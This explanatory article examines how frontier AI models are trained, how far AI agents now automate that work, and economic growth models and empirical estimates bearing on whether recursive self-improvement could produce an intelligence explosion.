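# Automated Training of Frontier AI Models and Whether It Can Advance the Frontier by Itself

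## How frontier models are trained and what it means to automate the work

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Making one takes a large staff, thousands of specialised processors and a long series of experiments. AI systems now do part of this work. In November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described how AI companies use agents, which are AI models that work in a loop with tools until they finish a task. The agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

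I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in 1964 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design machines better than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Experts disagree about whether current practice is the start of Good's feedback loop. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a day-and-a-half meeting of people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports two views. Some observers see the early stages of the loop, while others see a change more like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Knowing what the work consists of helps in judging between these views.

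### One training cycle

Frontier AI companies publish little about how they train their models. One detailed recent account is Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The company rates the model it describes as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which would put it somewhat behind the best models of its day.

The cycle starts with the architecture, the layout of the neural network. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which 35 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers propose changes to the architecture and test them by training a series of models of increasing size with and without the change. They use several sizes because an idea that helps a small model often does less for a large one. Microsoft AI calls the series a scaling ladder. Its models range from 365 million to 35.6 billion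 active parameters, though many comparisons use only the smaller ones.

The yardstick at this stage is pretraining loss, the average error of a model in predicting text it has not seen. On the ladder, loss falls as training cost rises, along a curve:

$$L = f(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

$C$ is the training compute, $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $E$ is the loss that remains however much compute is used. Suppose a new design reaches loss $L'$ with compute $C'$. Its efficiency gain is $f^{-1}(L')/C'$, the compute the old design would have needed to reach the same loss divided by the compute the new one used. A gain of 1.3 means that the old design would have needed 30% more compute. This factor is commonly called a compute multiplier. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which software turns it into capability.

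People still have to decide whether the formula should count arithmetic operations or training time. One rival layout scored 1.03 based on arithmetic operations and 0.82 based on training time on Microsoft's own hardware.

Developers prepare the training data in parallel. Microsoft AI gathered web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code. Programs removed menus and footers, deleted duplicates and near-duplicates, and sorted the rest by topic and quality. Language models made some of the finer decisions, such as which sections of a document to keep. People wrote special programs to extract text from valuable but difficult sites, checked samples for filtering mistakes, and labelled examples for the classifiers. The company chose to keep AI-written text out of pretraining, so its AI tools could remove text from the dataset but not add any of their own.

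Deciding how much of each source to use is harder, and Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models to do it. It scored each model by a weighted average of losses, with code making up half the weight. This score is a proxy metric, a substitute that is easier to measure than the result the developer wants. Microsoft AI wanted a model that would be useful after all the later training, but putting a model for every candidate mixture through that training would have taken too much compute.

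The proxy had given Microsoft AI the wrong answer once before. In an earlier generation of the model, small models trained on a science-heavy mixture predicted unseen science text better than those trained on a code-heavy one. The company then trained a larger model on each mixture, with 23 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens. The model trained on the code-heavy mixture overtook the other on science midway through training and finished ahead. The team's best guess is that two sources of good but repetitive science text caused the reversal. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. In that account, small models benefited from these sources, but the large one ran out of new things to learn from them.

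Judging by parameter and token counts, each of those two larger runs used more than two fifths as much computation as the later main run. This is experiment compute, the computing power used for testing ideas rather than for the final training run. Extra programmers, human or artificial, probably could not have got the same answer with much less of it.

Pretraining proper is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large body of data. MAI-Thinking-1 was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 processors, and the run required little human work. The loss jumped several times early on but recovered. Software frequently saved the state of the run and moved failed jobs to standby machines. Nobody changed the training settings during the run. It took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter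 per token. Microsoft AI reports that its processors sustained more than a fifth of their rated speed, which implies less than three weeks of uninterrupted running. Most of the human work came earlier, over five generations of the design and more than twenty separate optimisations of the training software.

Post-training, the later stages of training, turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. Microsoft AI relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. Training used more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and more than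 160,000 coding questions, according to the news summary *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

People decide what the model should practise and build the tasks, which the model then attempts over thousands of training steps. AI tools already save a good deal of the human labour. One frontier-company employee told the CSET workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice settings for a model), far more than one person could have built unaided.

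Developers evaluate a model throughout the training cycle and again at the end. Microsoft AI ran its finished model on public benchmarks, had people compare its answers side by side with those of other models, and had internal and independent testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Even the benchmarks need human judgement, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Copies of nearly every public test circulate on the code-sharing site GitHub, typically with solutions. Microsoft AI therefore built private tests to guide its daily decisions.

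### Degrees of automation

Toner and colleagues divide the human work into two jobs. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate the computing budget. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with engineering, especially coding.

A training tool is any software or AI agent that does part of this work in place of people. Tools differ in how much they settle without a person:

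| Kind of tool | What the machine settles | What people settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed software, such as a search over hyperparameters (settings like the learning rate) | The best values within a given range, by a procedure that programmers wrote in advance | The range, the score and the procedure |
| An agent that carries out a set task | How to write the code, repair the run or clean the data | Which task to do, and whether the result is good enough |
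| An agent that chooses its own experiments | What to try next, and when to drop an idea | The goal, the budget and what goes into the real model |
| A system that trains its successor | The whole cycle from architecture to evaluation | Nothing within the cycle |

Microsoft AI's search for a data mixture belongs largely in the top row, as does much of automated machine learning, a field that predates today's agents. Anthropic has published its own scale, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) adopts for its survey of 1,250 papers. The scale starts with the years before 2023, when people wrote all the code, then moves through chatbots, coding agents and agents that delegate work to other agents, and ends with agents that design and train the next model. In mid-2026, Anthropic placed current practice at the delegation stage. A group of 35 Chinese researchers has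 drawn up another scale, with five levels, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

These scales may not show who checks the work. An agent may pick its own experiments for a week and still wait for a person to approve what goes into the next model. Chen and colleagues therefore classify systems separately by whether a person reviews each change, audits the outcomes of automatic scoring, or does neither. Nearly all the papers in their survey use automatic scoring with a human audit. They also find that self-improvement works best where a proof checker or a test suite checks the results, and worst where the model judges its own. Training a frontier model doesn't fit neatly into either case. Loss is an objective measure, but Microsoft AI's data mixtures show that the loss from a small run can be misleading, and large runs are expensive.

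### Better models and better improvers

Several surveys from 2026 insist on a distinction that talk of "self-improving AI" tends to blur. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is the thing under improvement at round $k$, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback on it, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. With a fixed improver, a thousand rounds are still repeated optimisation, however good $X$ becomes. Recursive self-improvement requires that the improver itself change, and that later rounds use the changed version.

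*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that practises grasping. Its grip can improve steadily with a fixed learning procedure, but this becomes recursive only if the robot revises the procedure, keeps the revision and uses it to learn the next skill. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a software example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and keeps promising versions, which then take part in the next cycle of changes. In Hyperagents, a later system, one agent does the tasks and a second agent improves it, and the second agent can also be revised.

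It is difficult to show that an improver has got better. A later improver usually starts with a better system than its predecessor did and may have more computing time, so it can get better results without being more skilled. A clean test gives both improvers the same starting point and budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 26 studies that claim a better improver. It found that 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 report this test. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, conclude that systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings", and that nobody has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

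Researchers at a frontier company use its own best models, often before release, to build the next ones. Each new model therefore changes the system doing the improving, which makes the process recursive in the surveys' sense without any special design. How much difference this recursion makes is an open question.

Sources define "recursive self-improvement" differently. AISI uses it for the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses it for any process in which the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, even if people are involved, and adds the word "autonomous" where human direction is limited. Full automation and compounding gains can occur separately. A laboratory without people could progress at a constant pace, while one staffed by people could speed up every year because its tools keep improving.

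### Ordinary automation and recursive acceleration

What matters for the frontier is pace, and two terms keep the possibilities separate. In ordinary automation, a tool saves labour, time or money in training, but the models it helps to make do not speed up later progress any further. In recursive acceleration, progress speeds up because each better model is also a better maker of the next one. That takes a chain of three links:

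1. The tool adds research output.
2. The added output makes models improve faster than their earlier trend.
3. The better models make a better tool, with which the next round begins.

Microsoft AI's restart software is a clear example of ordinary automation. It saves engineers work on every run, but a good run doesn't improve the software. A coding agent is a less clear case, because it may well run on the model it helped build.

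The usual measure of added output is labour uplift, the factor by which AI raises the useful research work done per person. A large uplift in one activity can mean a small one overall. If writing code takes a third of a project's time, even an agent that cuts this to nothing makes the project only one and a half times as fast. More output also doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers with twice as many ideas ready to test may have to wait for the same processors. Models were already improving quickly before agents did any of the work, as companies added processors and staff, so another year of rapid improvement is not by itself evidence that agents have changed the pace.

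Better models may also fail to produce better tools. Liu and colleagues warn that an agent can become more capable without becoming better at producing further improvements. For example, a model may score higher on mathematics and coding benchmarks but be no better at guessing which experiment should get the next thousand processors. Even if all three links hold for a while, the process can still die out if each round brings a smaller gain than the one before. The growth equations of the feedback loop give the conditions under which this happens.

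### What it means to advance the frontier "on its own"

The phrase "on its own" has two meanings. It can mean "without human direction", where the system decides what to try and no person steers it, or "without extra compute", where progress comes from better methods with the same amount of computing power. A system that ran a laboratory unattended but needed twice as many processors every year to keep up its pace would be free of human direction but would depend on whoever buys the processors. If a team directs its AI tools at every step and keeps finding designs with an efficiency gain of 1.3, its progress depends on human direction but not on extra compute.

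Evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for the other. The share of code that agents write is relevant to how much humans direct the work, but not to whether the same amount of compute now produces a better model. Only comparisons at equal compute can settle that. Agents also use compute to run and to test their ideas, and Toner and colleagues list compute among the bottlenecks that could hold back automated research.

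"Frontier" also needs a careful definition, because a tool can help followers a great deal without helping the leader at all. In mid-2026 AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading companies' closed models on cybersecurity tasks. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Unlike the leader, followers know that the result is possible, can often read roughly how others achieved it, and can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, though it acknowledged that distillation is the faster way to acquire capabilities.

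An agent that automates this kind of catching up is worth a lot of money to the company that owns it. It can shrink the company's gap with the leading models from ten months to four without changing how fast those models improve. To advance the frontier, the agent has to help discover something the leading developer did not already know how to do.

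## The theory of the feedback loop and its limits

Suppose a company takes six months to make a new model, with two months of human work and four of waiting for computers to finish. If AI did all the human work instantly, the company would make models 1.5 times as fast. It could get this speedup only once, because no human time would be left to remove.

Most of that gain comes before full automation. An AI that makes the human part ten times as fast shortens the cycle to 4.2 months, a speedup of 1.43. A perfect AI can only raise the speedup to 1.5.

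This time budget assumes that the computing always takes four months. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, asked AI researchers what would hold back progress if AI could supply abundant research labour. Most named the time experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting for processors. But computing time can shrink too, because more efficient software gets the same result with less computation. The long-run effect of automation therefore depends on how long AI can keep improving the software.

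Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year. Automation could change that trend in three ways:

- It could bring a one-off gain. An AI finds a single improvement worth a compute multiplier of 1.3. The company moves about three months ahead of the old trend and stays there, but efficiency still only triples each year.
- It could bring a higher but steady growth rate. The company completes 1.5 times as many cycles a year, and each cycle brings the same gain as before. Efficiency now grows about fivefold every year.
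- It could bring a rising growth rate. Efficiency grows threefold in one year, fivefold in the next and twelvefold in the year after.

If a company isn't adding people and processors ever faster, only recursive acceleration can keep the growth rate rising.

### The growth model

Several recent studies adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Capability depends on effective compute, $A \times C$, where $C$ is training compute and $A$ is software efficiency. Research raises $A$ at the rate

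$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\,\left(L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency. On the right:

- $L$ is research labour, human and artificial together, and $K$ is experiment compute.
- $\alpha$ is the weight of labour in research, between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, doubling labour alone raises research effort by a factor of 1.4.
- $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the pace.
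- $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the more each past improvement slows the next.
- $\theta$ is a constant that sets the units.

The feedback enters through $L$. When AI does research, better software means more research labour, which the model writes as $L$ growing in proportion to $A^{\varepsilon}$. If experiment compute stays fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to

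$$A^{\alpha\lambda\varepsilon-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up only if $\alpha\lambda\varepsilon$ exceeds $\beta$. If they are equal, growth is steady. If $\beta$ is larger, $A$ keeps rising but ever more slowly.

A natural value for $\varepsilon$ is 1. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of processors, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AIs. A rough calculation in an online appendix, *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production*, also gives a value close to 1.

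With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the product $\alpha\lambda\varepsilon$ is 0.4. The table compares a value of $\beta$ just above this threshold with one just below it. In both cases, efficiency starts out tripling every year, and at that pace a tenfold gain would take 25 months.

| Gain in software efficiency | Time if β = 0.5 | Time if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 28 months | 22 months |
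| From 10 to 100 | 36 months | 18 months |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 45 months | 14 months |

The two cases end very differently, but they reach the first tenfold gain only six months apart, so they would be hard to distinguish from a short record of progress. With $\beta = 0.3$, the equation gives an infinite $A$ after about nine years. No real process can reach infinity, so the exponents would have to change before then.

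Good assumed that full automation would bring the faster case. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve.

The threshold applies to a company with fixed compute and no new staff. Real companies keep adding both, and this changes what a weak loop can do. Call $\alpha\lambda\varepsilon/\beta$ the strength of the loop. If people and processors keep growing at their usual rates, a loop with strength below 1 eventually multiplies the growth rate of $A$ by

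$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha\lambda\varepsilon/\beta}$$

A loop of strength 0.5 therefore doubles the growth rate of software efficiency, and the rate then stays at that level. Better models speed up progress by making better tools, but the faster rate lasts only while someone keeps paying for more people and processors. Better models may help pay for these. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop, in which capability brings in revenue and revenue buys compute.

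A tool that never improves has a smaller effect. If it multiplies research labour by a constant ten, with $\beta = 0.5$ and the other values as before, software efficiency ends up about six times as high as on the old trend. That puts the company about 20 months ahead, but growth gradually falls back to its old rate. Growth stays faster only if the uplift to research labour keeps increasing.

### How much extra labour a doubled pace requires

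METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates how much research labour such a speedup would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

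The calculation begins with effective compute. Progress comes partly from software and partly from extra training compute, and Cotra assumes that compute kept growing at its old rate. Software then has to supply all of the acceleration. If it supplied a share $p$ of the earlier progress, its own pace must rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1+p}{p}$$

The factor is 3 when $p = 1/2$ and 2.5 when $p = 2/3$, which matches Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3.

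Cotra then widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's estimates as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, which would require software to improve 2 to 2.4 times as fast.

To work out how much labour faster software progress needs, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) and ignores duplicated work ($\lambda = 1$). The pace of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a pace 2 to 3 times as fast needs 4 to 9 times the labour.

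That is the labour needed to start going faster. Keeping up the pace takes more, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Suppose software improves at 2.5 times its old pace for six months. Efficiency grows by a factor of 3.9 instead of 1.7, which makes it 2.3 times what it would have been. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the company by then needs about 10 times the original labour to keep up the pace, compared with about 6 times at the start. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it needs about 14 times. Cotra estimates about 10 but warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

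Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This differs from having ten times the staff, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

The result depends heavily on $\alpha$, the weight of labour. If $\alpha$ is one third, the labour needed grows as the cube of the software speedup, and the range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to the calculated figure. This is weak support for the calculation, because such self-reports tend to be too high and the model could have produced a wide range of answers.

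The calculation also starts from the pace of progress and works out how much labour would explain it, so it cannot show that AI caused the speedup. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that anyone who doubts that AI supplied so much labour must explain the faster progress in some other way. Hiring or the growth of experiment compute may have sped up, or each unit of research effort may now yield more than people thought.

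A doubled pace also does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold. A loop below the threshold, with a strength of 0.6 to 0.67, would eventually make software improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast in a company that keeps growing at its usual rate.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The easiest improvements come first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two that AI companies have already used up: removing duplicate text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and amount of training data. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

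Researchers estimate the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research, and rarely try to measure $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. If $r$ is 2, each doubling of research effort eventually doubles software efficiency twice. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) of the research group Epoch AI estimate $r$ for OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They express growth rates in natural logarithms, so 1.1 a year means tripling. Software efficiency grows at about 1.1, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They give compute a weight of two thirds because it takes up about that share of research spending. Research effort then grows at about 1.15, and $r$ comes to about 0.96.

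Other methods give different estimates. Tadepalli collects published estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision and one by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives only a range, and concludes that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has been growing.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
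|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, with effort counted in published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, with effort counted in published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
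| Forethought | Several kinds of AI software | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates of $r$ are a little above 1. Whether that is enough depends on experiment compute. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the threshold in the growth model becomes $\alpha r > 1$, where $\alpha$ is labour's weight in research. So $r$ must exceed 2 if that weight is one half, and 3 if it is one third. None of the central estimates reaches 2. Ho and Whitfill make this correction with a labour weight of one third, and all their estimates fall below 1.

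More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same processors. If the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to $A$, labour and experiments grow together and the correction no longer applies, because $\alpha$ drops out and $r > 1$ is enough for an explosion. Much of the disagreement about an explosion is therefore about whether experiments that need little compute are useful.

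The estimates are uncertain. Counts of papers miss ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use a component inspired by work on computer vision. Company data miss academic research. Ho and Whitfill think such gaps probably make measured returns too low. Researchers also disagree about how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year for language models, a difference large enough to double $r$.

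Tadepalli objects to the growth model itself because it treats quality and quantity of labour as interchangeable. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Progress then depends on both efficiency, which is the amount of AI labour that a given stock of processors supplies, and capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do. Neither can make up for the other, because abundant AI labour doesn't remove the delay while people finish their tasks, and AI that can do every task achieves little if there are too few copies of it.

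For a lasting acceleration, the returns on both capability and efficiency must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations.

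Tadepalli warns that the 49% reflects only how widely the published inputs vary and should not be read as the probability of an explosion. The outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves slowest, and it happens 85% of the time in the fifth where efficiency improves fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so it probably makes an explosion look easier than it would be.

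### Whether labour can replace compute

In the growth model, labour can replace compute without limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred times the labour makes research effort ten times as large, even if compute stays fixed. Sceptics doubt this because they see machine learning as an experimental science, in which extra researchers would soon just be waiting for results.

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. It replaces $L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$ with

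$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists often state it as the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. If $L$ and $K$ both equal 1 today and $K$ stays fixed, a negative $\rho$ makes $L^{\rho}$ shrink towards zero as labour grows, which gives $F$ a ceiling of $2^{-1/\rho}$. The table gives the pace of research as a multiple of today's.

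| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Acceleration cannot continue forever if there is a ceiling on how much labour can contribute. Once labour is so abundant that more of it hardly helps, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

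Tom Davidson of Forethought sets out this objection and argues against it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). A well-known estimate of $\sigma$ for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 6. Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer or faster ones.

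Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 hard to believe, because unlimited research talent with the same processors could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the hopeless ones early and optimise every piece of software. Davidson's best guess puts $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0, a range in which limited compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but could stop it later.

A commenter on Davidson's post finds a problem with the function itself. If a company had today's processors but only one, very slow researcher, the formula would cap that company at a few times its current speed, yet real companies with the same processors work far faster than that. The ceilings in the table assume that labour and compute are in balance today, which nobody has shown.

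There is little direct evidence from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, while compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu use this method to estimate $\sigma$ at 2.58, far above the level at which a ceiling appears.

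Whitfill and Wu then replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, because frontier models grew enormously over the same decade and experiments close to frontier size became much more expensive. This measure gives an estimate of −0.10 for $\sigma$. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

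Both figures are weakly supported. The estimates use only 27 yearly observations, and for lack of better data Whitfill and Wu assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a particular problem for the second estimate. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments.

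The argument then depends on how often researchers need large experiments. Davidson points out that companies can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than a decade ago, yet software progress has not slowed. Microsoft AI's experience supports both sides, since tests on small models were enough to judge many design changes but gave misleading results about the company's data mixture.

METR's finding adds a little evidence. According to Davidson's 2026 article, progress at Anthropic doubled without any faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck. This is consistent with the table, where no amount of labour could make software improve 2.5 times as fast if $\rho = -1$. Milder bottlenecks remain possible, because with ten times the labour the results in the other rows differ by less than today's pace. The differences become clear only when labour has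 grown a thousandfold.

Time sets a further limit that neither formula includes. If labour becomes infinite and no ceiling applies, the growth model gives infinite progress at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not achieve this in five minutes. Experiments take time to run, and some cannot start until others have produced results.

### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

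The growth model also assumes that a software improvement multiplies training efficiency by the same factor at any size of training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and had found little sign that the gains depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that total by removing well-known improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed.

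Most of the improvements gave less than a factor of 2 each, and their combined effect was little more than a third of the product of their separate effects. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scale, even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested.

They favour the explanation that the largest gains grow with the size of the training run. They compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, their measurements imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

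This is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. But the two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the key measurement by 25% in either direction.

If they are right, part of the apparent progress in software comes from larger training runs. They estimate that efficiency at small scale may have improved only about 20-fold over the period. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three tenths of the 22,000-fold gain, so an estimate of $r$ based on small-scale progress would be about three tenths as large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly notes that if progress depends on scale, new methods may add much more capability at a large compute budget than at a small one.

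Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals $\min(A, C) \times C$, where $A$ is the quality of the software and $C$ is the training compute. Better software helps until $A$ reaches $C$, then adds nothing until the company trains on more compute. An AI system confined to a fixed number of processors would reach this limit however good a researcher it was. It might also overlook the best ideas, because an algorithm that performs very well at large scale can look ordinary in a small test.

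They also reply that companies may have found algorithms that favour large runs because the companies expected to make them. Academic groups with little compute already look for methods that suit small runs. An AI system with fixed compute might do the same and find a long series of improvements that companies had no reason to look for. Nobody has yet tested how long such a series would be.

### How strong the loop is now

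Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop at once using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Historically, multiplying effective compute by 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms) has added about 6.5 points. They assume the returns to research are 1, so software efficiency grows at the same rate as research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 6.5 points must therefore multiply research effort by at least 2.7, or about 15% per point.

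They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of roughly 0.56.

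That figure is probably too high for the period as a whole, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their productivity, and labour is only part of research effort. But it is an average, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

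The calibration also predates METR's assessment. Davidson's 2026 article concludes from the assessment that each point on the index now brings much more research labour than Davidson had expected, that compute bottlenecks remain very plausible, and that the question "could still go either way".

Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. AI is likely to help with some parts of training more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose two steps in training each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computation needed for that step almost to zero, training becomes nearly twice as efficient, and then progress stops until someone improves the other step.

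Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take a lot of resources to check. But in the history that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, most of the gain came from a new architecture, the transformer.

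## Controlled tests of agents on small training jobs

The growth model assumes that AI can do useful research. One way to test this is to give an agent a training job, a score to improve and a budget, and measure how much it improves the score. The models being trained mostly have between about 100 million and 4 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model, so an agent can try many ideas in a few days. These tests mainly provide evidence about the first link of the chain, in which a tool adds research output.

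### Speeding up a small training run

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

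The figure of 52 depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and frontier companies have already removed much of the waste from their own code. It is therefore not a compute multiplier for real training, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world speedup. The comparison between models is more useful because the task stayed the same. In eleven months, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it.

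AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this kind of loop popular in early 2026 with a public program called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the code that trains nanochat, a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes on one processor. The agent keeps the change if the loss falls, then tries another. It can run hundreds of experiments with little supervision. The newsletter Latent Space reports that Karpathy's agent found about 20 changes whose gains added up and carried over beyond the model it had tested them on.

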